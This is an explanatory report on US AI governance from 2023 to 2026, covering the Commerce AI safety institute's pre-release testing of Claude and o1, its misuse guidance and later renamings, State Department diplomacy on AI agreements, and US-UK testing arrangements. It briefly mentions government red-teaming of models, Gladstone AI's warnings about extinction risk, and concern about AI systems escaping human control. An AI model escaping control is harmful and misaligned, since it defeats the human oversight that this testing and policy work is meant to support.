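o1's clearest advance was in cryptography. In the American hacking test, it solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* found that it was otherwise mostly level with existing models or behind them. Its low software engineering score may partly reflect its trouble using tools.

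These scores are rough. The upgraded Claude was also a comparison model in the o1 report, where it scored 46% on the apprentice tasks, up from 36% a month earlier. The model was the same, but the UK AISI counted 13 tasks at that level instead of 14. The report also gives o1's apprentice score as 46% in its opening summary but 36% in the detailed results. The 36% is probably correct, since NIST's summary repeats it. The institutes spent much less on each test than a person would have charged to do the same tasks, so a determined user with more money might have got better results from either model.

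OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its safety report on o1 but did not include the results. Readers could not see the institutes' findings until 18 December, almost two weeks after the release.

Both tests were useful for learning how to test, and they showed that two governments could examine a model together and give the developer their findings before its release. They were weaker as a check on safety, because the institutes had little time and there was no agreed score at which a company should delay a release.

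### Guidance on misuse

The US AISI's first draft guidance, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), came out on 26 July 2024. It advises developers on how to stop people from deliberately using their models to cause harm, for example through cyberattacks, biological weapons or fake images of real people. It has seven objectives:

1. Anticipate how people might misuse a model.
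2. Plan how to manage those risks.
3. Protect the model from theft.
4. Measure the risk of misuse.
5. Reduce the risk before release.
6. Watch for misuse after release and respond to it.
7. Tell the public about the risks and how the developer manages them.

Kelly told CSIS that 21 recommended practices came under these objectives. The order of the objectives sometimes matters. For example, a company that has not protected its model from theft cannot rely on safeguards, because a thief could remove them.

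The guidance was voluntary, but Kelly hoped that customers would help enforce it. In Allen's example, a bank's technology chief could read the guidance and ask Google or Microsoft to show that they followed it. This could work for large customers with technical staff, but it would have less effect on models that anyone can download without dealing with the developer.

The draft was 27 pages long and open for comments until 9 September, MeriTalk reported. Kelly had hoped to finish it by the end of 2024. Instead, the institute published a second draft in mid-January 2025, days before Biden left office. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments until 15 March, so any final version would be up to the new administration.

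### The plan for global engagement on standards

NIST published its plan for global engagement on AI standards on Biden's deadline, the same day as the misuse guidance. It had released a draft for comment in April. The plan came from NIST as a whole, which already coordinated the government's work on AI standards through a committee of officials from different agencies.

Shared standards help both governments and companies test AI models. If two governments measure a model's hacking ability differently, a company has to run two sets of tests, and neither government can easily use the other's results. Allen gave the example of an imaginary safety score. Europe might insist on a ten and the United States accept a five, but they could still agree on what each score meant. Kelly agreed that this was one of the outcomes she wanted.

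The plan sorted subjects by how ready they were for standards. Terminology was ready, for example, but methods for explaining why a model gave a particular answer needed much more research first. This was sensible, because a standard based on poor science can make a bad test harder to replace.

NIST had already started some of the practical work by producing "crosswalks", documents that match parts of its AI Risk Management Framework with another country's guidance. Tabassi's presentation lists two, which NIST completed with Singapore in November 2023 and with Japan in April 2024. A company that followed the Japanese guidance could use the crosswalk to see which parts of the American framework it already met. Such a document needs no treaty, and the technical agencies can write most of it themselves.

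### The TRAINS taskforce

The US AISI needed help from agencies with secret or specialised knowledge. Experts from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reviewed records of o1's hacking attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

On 20 November 2024 the institute created a permanent group for this kind of work, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chaired. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the other initial members as the Defense Department, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop tests together, assess national security risks, and try to make models misbehave. The work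 covered subjects including nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

The State Department was not an initial member. It may have joined later, since NIST's May 2026 update mentions more than ten participating agencies but does not name them. Leaving State out made some sense because it had no laboratories or testing staff to contribute, but it meant that the officials responsible for talking to other governments about AI risks were not in the group that measured those risks. They could still ask Commerce for its findings, and Kelly told CSIS that her institute was working closely with State.

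### The reporting rule

Biden's 2023 order also told Commerce to require any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report its plans, security measures and safety test results. An operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Running at full speed, 10,000 chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second would take about four months to reach that threshold. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, and also covered very large computing clusters.

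Kelly told CSIS that most models on the market in July 2024 had been trained with about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the main threshold. The requirement was therefore aimed at the next generation of models.

BIS ran the reporting system because it already administered the relevant part of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and gather information about it. NIST had no such power. Keeping reporting separate from testing may also have helped the US AISI, since companies might have shared less with a testing body that could also punish them. Kelly said the two agencies worked closely, and that what her institute learned about good testing would help BIS decide what to ask.

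Companies began reporting to Commerce before it had a detailed rule. By October 2024 they had told the department about their safety tests, plans to train powerful models and large computing clusters, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). In September BIS had proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. The government would keep the information confidential, so outside researchers would not see it.

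Kelly acknowledged that a dangerous model might stay below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, because developers were learning to make smaller models perform better. She named GPT-4o and Anthropic's Sonnet as examples of this progress. The US AISI instead looked for large increases in ability, whatever a model's size. That is a better guide to danger, but it is harder to write into a rule, because before training a model, a company knows how much computing it plans to use but can only guess what the model will be able to do.

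BIS had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order, and the proposal went no further. The revocation ended the instruction to collect the reports but did not change the Defense Production Act, so Trump could have issued a similar instruction.

### The institute's budget

Congress gave the institute $10 million for 2024. Biden asked for much more for 2025, but the institute never received the increase. Accounts of his request give either $47.7 million or $50 million, and the second figure is probably the first rounded up.

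Allen put the British institute's budget at £50 million a year, or about $65 million. That was more than six times the American budget, although most of the companies whose models the two institutes tested were American. With the full increase, the US AISI's budget would have been roughly three-quarters of the British institute's.

The difference limited what the Americans could do. In the Claude and o1 tests, the US AISI relied mainly on tests that university researchers and others had already published, while the UK AISI had many private ones. Private tests cost more to develop, but it is harder for a developer to train a model for them, deliberately or by accident. Kelly said her staff had been able to use British testing work, including Inspect, a free software platform for evaluating models.

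### Attempts to put the institute into law

Two bills in 2024 would have given the institute a basis in law. The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act, led by Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, would have authorised the institute at NIST. The House's AI Advancement and Reliability Act would have created a similar centre under a different name. Both passed committee, but neither received a vote in the full chamber.

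Large AI companies supported authorisation in letters to Congress. They had practical reasons to want a permanent institute, which would give them a single technical body to deal with and could persuade other countries to use compatible tests. The institute also had no power to fine them. Critics, notably the Republican senator Ted Cruz, worried that safety standards would lead to regulation and slow American companies down. Voluntary guidance can become compulsory if a later law or government contract refers to it, though Congress could have limited this in the bills.

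Congress returned to the subject in 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published that July, describes two proposals:

- **The AI Security and Innovation Act** would write the institute's existing duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The House Science Committee considered it in late June. Some members wanted to authorise more money, but a procedural rule prevented it.
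- **The Great American AI Act**, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million. It would also move the institute out of NIST, though not out of Commerce, and let it license private auditors of AI models. Frontier developers would have to hire an auditor but would not have to follow its advice.

The larger proposal ran into trouble because most Democrats thought its provision to override state AI laws was too broad. Its sponsors then tried to pass parts of it separately. Neither proposal had become law when Transformer's article appeared.

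Some lawmakers had discussed moving the institute to another department, such as Energy, War or State. They saw a possible conflict between Commerce's main purpose, promoting economic growth, and the job of finding faults in a major industry's products. State appealed to them for its experience in diplomacy, but moving the institute there would have separated it from NIST's scientists. The smaller bill provided only for a study of whether the institute should leave NIST.

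### From the US AISI to CAISI

Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. The department kept it within NIST but gave it a new mission. It would still test models for voluntary partners and concentrate on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems, including their possible hidden weaknesses, and track the competition between countries.

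Another new task was to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. In 2024 Kelly had wanted the institute to help countries agree on what safe AI should look like. Arguing against other countries' regulations is closer to diplomacy or trade policy than to testing, so the change increased the overlap with State. The new emphasis also appears in a March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026), where CAISI's five priorities included spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, and tracking competition with China.

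The testing nevertheless grew. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and disclosed that it had renegotiated its earlier ones to fit its new instructions. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, which makes it easier to measure what a model can do. The agreements allowed tests in classified settings, with feedback from TRAINS members. Later that month Commerce removed the details of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reported.

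CAISI's influence did not grow with its workload. In 2026 Commerce formally made the government's decision to restrict exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested Mythos shortly before Anthropic took it offline, but Transformer reported that the outcome depended more on arguments among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders than on those tests. Transformer also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had published lists of weaknesses that the British institute found in their recent models, but had published none credited to CAISI. The published lists may understate CAISI's work, because some of it is secret.

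CAISI also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST became acting director. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. However, NIST's website carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the ban may have started after that assessment appeared or applied only to some reports.

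CAISI changed its name again after Trump told agencies in September 2026 to call AI "super intelligence", becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows that its mission is almost the same, with "SI" in place of "AI". It still describes itself as the industry's main government contact for testing, although Trump's June 2026 memorandum ended its formal mandate for that role.

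The centre's regular budget is still $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). A loan from a government technology fund adds about $5 million a year for two years. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear political advisers could change or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think closer contact with the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

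## State's part: diplomacy on AI rules and norms

In 2024 the State Department won broad support for general principles on AI, most visibly at the United Nations, but most of the resulting agreements were voluntary. The United States also signed a treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but it had not taken effect by autumn 2026 because too few signatories had ratified it. State's agreements dealt mainly with human rights, economic development and poorer countries' access to AI, and less with the dangerous abilities of frontier models, which Commerce was testing.

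### Which office handled which question

The Cyber bureau and the special envoy's office, both then under Fick, handled general diplomacy on AI, including work with the Group of Seven (G7) and the European Union, according to *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024), the record of a November 2023 Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing. In his written testimony, *Statement for the Record* (2023), Fick said USAID led work on AI for development, in partnership with his team. Another official, Matthew Graviss, was responsible for the department's own use of AI.

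The US Mission to the United Nations, led by Ambassador Linda Thomas-Greenfield, took the American resolution on AI to the General Assembly. State's arms control bureau, under Assistant Secretary Mallory Stewart, worked with the Pentagon on military uses of the technology.

The Biden administration deliberately kept civilian and military talks apart. A senior official told reporters that the UN resolution left out military uses because the United States wanted every country to agree to it, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). Many campaigners wanted a legal ban on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and China wanted some freedom to develop them. Separate talks made agreement easier, but companies and armed forces can use the same AI model, and none of State's agreements covered both civilian and military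 uses.

### The May 2024 strategy

State built its international cyberspace and digital policy strategy around "digital solidarity", the idea that countries should work towards shared goals, help each other build technical skills, and support each other after cyberattacks. It contrasted this with "digital sovereignty", which it associated with governments that kept data inside their borders or favoured domestic suppliers. Solidarity also suited American business, because State planned to keep arguing against data localisation rules and digital services taxes, which fall heavily on American technology companies.

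The strategy set priorities for three to five years. State wanted to develop shared AI principles with other governments through the G7, the Council of Europe, the United Nations and several other forums. It also planned to lead a group of agencies working on detecting and labeling AI-generated content.

The strategy's chapter on AI governance lists many risks, including discrimination, unfair competition, loss of privacy, cyberattacks and surveillance by authoritarian governments. It does not mention biological weapons or systems escaping human control, both of which had worried governments at Bletchley Park six months earlier. Elsewhere, the strategy does call for joint investment in the science of measuring and evaluating advanced AI.

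In its strategy, State also wrote that it would "lead the interagency process" on cyber and digital technology diplomacy. This fitted its coordinating role under Biden's 2023 order but could not override Commerce's lead on AI standards. State was more careful about standards, writing that it was building up its ability to take part directly in standards organisations "in cooperation with" Commerce. The strategy also listed the April 2024 memorandum between Commerce's AI safety institute and its British counterpart among American efforts to govern AI.

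### The main agreements

| Agreement | Date | Who negotiated it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly resolution on AI | 21 March 2024 | US Mission to the UN, with more than 120 countries | Not binding |
| G7 code of conduct | October 2023 | G7 governments, led by Japan | Voluntary guidance for companies |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Open for signature from 5 September 2024 | Council of Europe members and the EU, with the United States as an observer | Binding on those that ratify it, once in force |
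| Political Declaration on military AI | February 2023, revised that November | Drafted by the United States, then offered to others | Not binding |
| Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI | 23 September 2024 | State and eight companies | Pledges of money and services |

### The UN resolution

The resolution was the General Assembly's first on AI. American officials negotiated the text for several months with countries including Russia, China and Cuba, according to PBS's *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts to ensure artificial intelligence*. The draft of 11 March, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), had 55 sponsors, not including China. Ten days later, the Assembly adopted the American proposal without a vote, with China and 122 other countries as co-sponsors, according to DW's *UN General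 Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024).

Much of the text is about development. Governments resolved to narrow the gap between countries in access to AI, and called for helping poorer countries with technology, training and money. In its strongest wording, the text calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law.

On safety, the resolution encourages governments to promote testing before a system is used, ways for outsiders to report faults and misuse, and labels on AI-generated content. Each government can do this "where appropriate" and according to its own priorities. It does not specify any tests or single out a class of especially dangerous models.

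The consensus was unusual, but joining it required little of countries. An article in a journal of the American Society of International Law, *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), points out that the resolution created no rules, no process for drafting a treaty and no international body. Thomas-Greenfield called the resolution "just the first step". The next step came in July 2024, when the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, with American support, on helping developing countries build their AI skills. The United States and China evidently found it easier to agree on development than on limits to their own companies.

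### The G7 code of conduct

In July 2023, the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven American AI developers, and eight more companies joined in September. Under Japan's leadership, the G7 then wrote an international code that "draws heavily" on those commitments, as Fick told the Senate.

The code has eleven points. Developers of advanced AI should look for and reduce risks before and after release, publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and protect their systems against outside attackers and disloyal staff. Governments committed only to promoting the code, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty.

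In May 2024 State was trying to persuade more countries and companies outside the G7 to accept the code. Japan launched a group of countries supporting it the same month. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) opened a system for companies to report how they follow the code. Outsiders can now compare these reports, although the companies write them themselves.

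### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the European Union. The talks on its AI convention took about two years, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study by the Berlin think tank GPPi.

The main dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain wanted it to cover only public bodies, unless a country chose to include its companies. They threatened not to sign if it covered companies automatically, and the talks stalled in January 2024, according to Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024).

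American industry supported this position. On 24 January, during the same round of talks, the software trade association SIIA released a letter urging Blinken to keep binding standards for companies out of the treaty (*Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter*, 2024). The letter argued that Congress was still debating American rules and that the United States should not give up its authority to "an unelected European body". But civil society groups warned in an open letter, quoted in the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty*, that a treaty that left out companies and broadly exempted national security would do little to protect people.

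The negotiators compromised in Article 3. A country that joins must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. It must also address the risks from other companies' use of AI, but it can choose how. The declarations in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, show how much these choices differ. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations directly to private companies, and the European Union will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine promised only to take "other appropriate measures". The United States did not get companies excluded entirely, but it could have joined on the same terms as Ukraine.

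The United States signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the first day it could, but signing alone does not make a country a full party. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members (Council of Europe, 2024). By autumn 2026 it had 21 signatories, but only the European Union had ratified it, in May 2026. Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, three member countries still have to ratify, along with one other signatory.

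American ratification looks unlikely. It would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and *International CoE Convention on AI* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Covington, noted that the country had no federal AI law to carry out the convention. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports a broader explanation for the delay from Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer. Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that governments improve their reputations by signing a binding treaty without having to change their own laws straight away.

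The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires signatories not to act in ways that would defeat a treaty's purpose, even before they ratify it. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention either, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law. In practice, this requirement is unlikely to restrain American AI policy much.

### The declaration on military AI

State presented the first version of the military declaration at a conference in The Hague in February 2023. By March 2024, 54 countries, including the United States, supported the declaration.

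*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reproduces the declaration's ten measures with a commentary. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, had helped develop the declaration. Under these measures, governments should check that their use of military AI is lawful and have senior officials oversee the systems whose failure would matter most. They should give each system a clear purpose, test it throughout its life, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. They should also train users not to trust a system's advice automatically.

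These measures apply to all military AI, from weapons to payroll software, whereas the long-running UN talks cover only autonomous weapons. But the declaration leaves a lot to each government's judgement. For example, it asks for "appropriate" care and safeguards, and it doesn't ask armed forces to let anyone but their own staff audit their systems. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that passage. Lawfare, a national security law site, urged Washington to seek agreement on those nuclear norms again.

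State and the Pentagon held the first meeting of the declaration's supporters at the University of Maryland on 19 and 20 March 2024. The meeting drew 161 representatives from 60 countries, according to *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024) by CISSM, the university centre that co-hosted the meeting. Fourteen of the countries had not endorsed the declaration and came as observers.

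The participants set up three working groups. The United States and Bahrain led one on testing and technical safeguards, Canada and Portugal led one on training and documentation, and Austria led one on legal reviews and senior oversight. Stewart told Breaking Defense that governments needed a place to discuss practical problems with each other in private, which larger conferences that included campaigners could not offer. Meeting in private may well have made the discussions franker, but it also made it harder for outsiders to judge whether any country had changed its practices.

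On 24 December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

### The partnership with AI companies

In August 2024 Fick told The Washington Times (2024) that developing countries would react with a "massive and well-funded backlash" if they did not soon get fair access to AI. He wanted American companies to provide it for uses that few governments would object to, such as weather forecasting, farming and medical diagnosis. But he said the United States would have to restrict adversaries' access to talent, data or computing power to hold them back on the most advanced systems, and that it could stay ahead for long only by innovating faster.

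Blinken launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI in September 2024, during the UN General Assembly's annual meeting. State joined Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in promising more than $100 million to give developing countries access to models and computing power, train people to use them, and build local datasets, including some in languages that existing models handle badly.

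The $100 million headline figure is difficult to interpret because each company describes its contribution differently in the U.S. State Department's *United States and Eight Companies Launch the Partnership for Global Inclusivity* (2024). Anthropic offered up to $1 million in access to its models, and OpenAI an initial $1 million. IBM listed up to $45 million in expertise and technology by the end of 2028, extending an existing programme. Microsoft listed more than $12 billion of investment in data centres, internet connections and training, which is obviously not part of the $100 million, and much of it looks like ordinary business expansion.

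State's own share was $33 million, and some of it depended on Congress. About $12 million was for programmes that used AI to promote democracy, human rights and labour rights. Only $1.2 million was specifically for helping governments write AI policy, and that was for countries in the Organization of American States. Applicants had until 31 January 2025 to propose projects, according to the U.S. State Department's *Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI*. By then Trump had been in office for eleven days and had frozen most foreign aid pending a review.

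### The playbook and research agenda

At the same event, Blinken released the AI in Global Development Playbook and the Global AI Research Agenda, about five weeks before the deadline in Biden's 2023 order. The playbook advises governments and aid organisations on using AI for development, and the research agenda is meant to encourage joint research between countries. State had also published a guide in July on how to assess and manage AI's effects on human rights.

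Within a year, in July 2025, the Trump administration closed USAID, one of the main sponsors of these documents, and moved what remained of its work into State.

### Frontier risks and the Gladstone study

The G7 code came closest to the work of the US AISI, because it asked developers of advanced systems to test them and report the results. The UN resolution and the Council of Europe convention could apply to frontier models, but they address AI in general. For example, the convention clearly applies to a biased system for deciding welfare claims, but its requirements for a company whose model could help someone make a biological weapon are much less clear.

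This emphasis came partly from the forums State worked in. Only a few countries had companies that could build a frontier model, while every country had an interest in access to AI and in protecting its citizens from unfair decisions. State's main agreements of 2024 placed no new legal duties on developers of frontier models.

One study that State paid for proposed much stricter rules. In November 2022 the department hired Gladstone AI, a small American company, for $250,000 to examine the national security risks of advanced AI. Gladstone interviewed more than 200 people, including government officials and employees of leading AI companies, and published its report in March 2024, warning that the most advanced systems could, in the worst case, threaten human extinction.

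Gladstone wanted Congress to ban training AI models with more than a certain amount of computing power, a limit that a new federal agency would set. Companies would need the government's permission to train and release models above a second, lower limit. Gladstone also proposed that the government urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run a copy. It called for tighter controls on AI chips and more money for research on making advanced systems safe.

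The report stated that its recommendations did not reflect the views of State or the US government. State's strategy two months later confirmed this, as it promoted voluntary commitments and did not propose licences or a limit on computing power. The report shows that some officials wanted advice on extreme risks before most governments were discussing them, but it is poor evidence of what State itself believed.

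### Whether diplomacy needed American law

Fick thought the United States had to settle its own rules before it could lead other countries. "We do need to get our own house in order," he told the Senate in November 2023, as MeriTalk reported. He believed a country's foreign policy reflects what it does at home, so an American proposal would have more legitimacy and moral authority if the United States already followed it. State also acknowledged in its 2024 strategy that American diplomacy depended partly on consistent action at home.

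Fick thought diplomacy should continue even before Congress acted. In the same testimony, he said that Biden's 2023 order already let the United States lead "by example" and that the president wanted to work with Congress on a lasting law.

Seth Center argued more fully for going ahead without shared laws. In early 2024, as deputy envoy, he accepted that countries would write different rules but thought they could still agree on how to manage the risks. He included China because its companies were also building powerful systems, according to Nextgov's *US has shared AI security interests with 'every country around the world'*. Another, more practical argument for this approach was that AI was changing quickly and Congress might take years to pass a law.

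State's results support Center's position on voluntary agreements. The G7 code and the UN resolution were adopted without any American AI law, and company promises gave the G7 enough of a domestic example to build on. Fick's argument is stronger for treaties. In the Council of Europe talks, industry cited the lack of settled American rules as one reason to keep companies out of the convention, and that lack remains an obstacle to carrying it out.

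Biden's order gave American diplomats a domestic example to show other governments, but only until Trump revoked it. Other governments had good reason to doubt that American policy would last, whatever they thought of its content.

### State's AI offices since 2024

Fick left in January 2025. On 22 April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a reorganisation that moved the Cyber bureau from the deputy secretary's supervision to the department's economic side, according to Defense One's *Read the State Department's new org chart* (2025). The bureau now reported to the Under Secretary for Economic Growth, Energy and Environment. *Rubio downgrades cyber-AI office in major State Dept. reorganization* (Weber, 2025) described this change as a demotion. Rubio defended the wider reorganisation by calling the department "bloated" and bureaucratic.

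The new plan omitted the special envoy's office. Rubio also abolished the post of under secretary for civilian security, democracy and human rights, according to Just Security (2025). This removed a senior advocate for the rights that featured heavily in State's 2024 agreements.

State formally launched a Bureau of Emerging Threats in March 2026, and it took over much of the security work. The bureau has offices for cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, disruptive technology, space security and threat assessment. It is meant to focus on adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including their use of AI for spying or military advantage, according to Security Today's *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* (2026). Its head, Anny Vu, reports to the under secretary for arms control, according to Expert Insights' *US State Department Launches Bureau Of Emerging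 Threats* (2026).

Critics objected to the split before it took effect. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations told Cybersecurity Dive that it would cause the "fragmentation and turf battles" that the Cyber bureau had been created partly to prevent. Annie Fixler of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another think tank, said that it went against Congress's decision to bring the work together (Livesay, 2025, *FDD sees potential cyber coordination issues under State Dept. reorganization plan*). One argument for the new arrangement is that specialists in hostile uses of technology can work more closely with arms control experts. But many AI questions are both economic and military. For example, a country that wants to buy American AI systems may also give China a way to gain access to them.

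Trump's later instructions fit this division. In July 2025 he assigned State part of the work of promoting American AI exports, which belongs naturally with the economic offices. In June 2026 he requested a plan for working with allies against foreign AI threats, which is closer to the new bureau's work. Neither task has much in common with the broad agreements on rights and development that State pursued in 2024.

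## Direct agreements between the US institute and foreign governments

The US AISI's main foreign agreement was a memorandum of understanding with Britain, which Raimondo signed on 1 April 2024. The institute also began a technical dialogue with the European Union and had looser arrangements with Japan and Singapore. None of these was legally binding, so Commerce could make them without Senate approval and with much less involvement from State than a treaty requires.

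### How a Commerce body came to deal with foreign governments

NIST had worked directly with foreign governments' laboratories for decades before the US AISI existed. Measurements are most useful when other countries accept them. For example, an American company selling machine parts in Germany needs a millimetre to be the same length in both countries. In 1999 NIST and the national measurement institutes of more than 30 other countries arranged to recognise each other's calibration certificates. The heads of the institutes signed the arrangement themselves, and it is not a treaty.

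Comparing test results for AI models with a foreign institute was a natural extension of this work, but it was more sensitive because the results can contain a company's secrets or show an attacker what a model can do.

Biden's 2023 order supported such contacts by putting Commerce in charge of cooperation with allies on AI standards.

### The memorandum with Britain

Raimondo signed the memorandum with Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, and neither country's foreign minister signed it. It took effect immediately, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*.

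The British government published a summary instead of the full text. In the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes set out five intentions:

- to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including the methods, infrastructure and procedures;
- to carry out at least one joint test of a model that the public could already use;
- to work together on technical safety research;
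- to explore exchanging staff;
- to share information about all their activities, within the limits of national laws and their contracts.

The US and UK institutes did more joint testing than they had promised, examining both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. They made less progress on a shared approach to testing, since each still ran its own set of evaluations.

The promise on staff was weak, because agreeing to "explore" doesn't commit either side to sending anyone. The British AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* described a firmer agreement to "share model access and enable expert talent transfers". The government's summary, which doesn't mention sharing access to models, is probably the better guide to what the two sides promised, since its purpose was to set out the memorandum's terms.

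Each institute depended on companies for access to unreleased models, and a company could use its contract with one institute to stop it from sharing certain details with the other.

The summary includes no budget, deadlines or procedure for settling disagreements. It also doesn't cover what the governments would do if a test showed a model was dangerous, or whether either government could stop a company from giving its model to the other's institute, a question that became important in 2026.

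The two governments also planned to make similar arrangements with other countries and work with them on international standards for safety testing. These plans overlapped with State's task of establishing an international framework for AI.

### The dialogue with the European Union

State had a larger formal role in the institute's contacts with the European Union. These went through the Trade and Technology Council, which the United States and the EU had set up in 2021 to coordinate their policies. Its three American chairs were Blinken, Raimondo and Katherine Tai, the US Trade Representative, so State and Commerce had equal rank on the council.

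The council met in Leuven, Belgium, on 4 and 5 April 2024, a few days after Raimondo signed the British memorandum. It announced a dialogue between the US AISI and the EU's AI Office on the science of evaluating AI, including benchmarks and possible risks. Kelly and Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, held the first session in Washington in July. They discussed ways to identify AI-generated content, governments' computing facilities, and public uses of AI such as weather forecasting.

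These subjects were less sensitive than the weapons and hacking tests that the Americans shared with the British. Caution made sense because the AI Office was preparing to enforce the EU's AI Act, which lets it fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. An American company might have been less willing to show the US AISI an unreleased model if it thought the results could reach EU regulators. The two bodies could avoid this problem by discussing methods without exchanging companies' results.

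### Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada

The institute's arrangements with other countries were less detailed. When Biden and Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, met in Washington in April 2024, they promised cooperation between their countries' institutes. In June, Raimondo and Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced shared principles on AI and plans for closer work between their countries' AI safety bodies. NIST had already matched parts of its risk framework with Japanese and Singaporean guidance, which gave both efforts some practical work to build on.

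South Korea and Canada opened their institutes only in November 2024. Neither seems to have made a separate agreement with the US AISI that year, though both joined the international network of institutes.

### How an agency makes a non-binding agreement

Whether an agreement is binding depends mainly on what the governments intend, and the wording is the best evidence of that. Officials who want a non-binding document usually write that the parties "intend" to act and avoid words such as "shall". The British summary uses "intend" as its main verb.

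A US agency must consult the Secretary of State before concluding a binding international agreement. Under the State Department's Circular 175 procedure, officials must get written permission to negotiate or sign one. Their request explains the legal authority for the agreement and its effects on foreign policy. The procedure does not cover non-binding documents, but agencies are expected to ask State's lawyers if it is unclear whether a document is binding.

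Congress knew much less about non-binding agreements until it amended the Case-Zablocki Act in 2022. The original act, from 1972, required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of binding agreements that had not gone to the Senate as treaties. The amended act also covers some non-binding ones. State's regulation, in the eCFR's *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), applies to every agency that negotiates international agreements, including Commerce. For a non-binding agreement, the process has four steps:

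1. The agency that negotiated the agreement judges whether it could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on American foreign policy.
2. If so, the agency sends State the text within 15 days of concluding it.
3. State's Under Secretary for Political Affairs reviews a monthly list of these agreements and approves sending them to Congress.
4. State sends Congress the texts with an explanation of their legal authority, and later publishes most of them online.

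The first and third steps come from the State Department's explanation of its 2023 rule. The under secretary approves the report to Congress, not the agreement itself, so under these rules Commerce could sign the British memorandum without State's formal permission. Commerce also made the first decision on whether Congress needed to see the memorandum.

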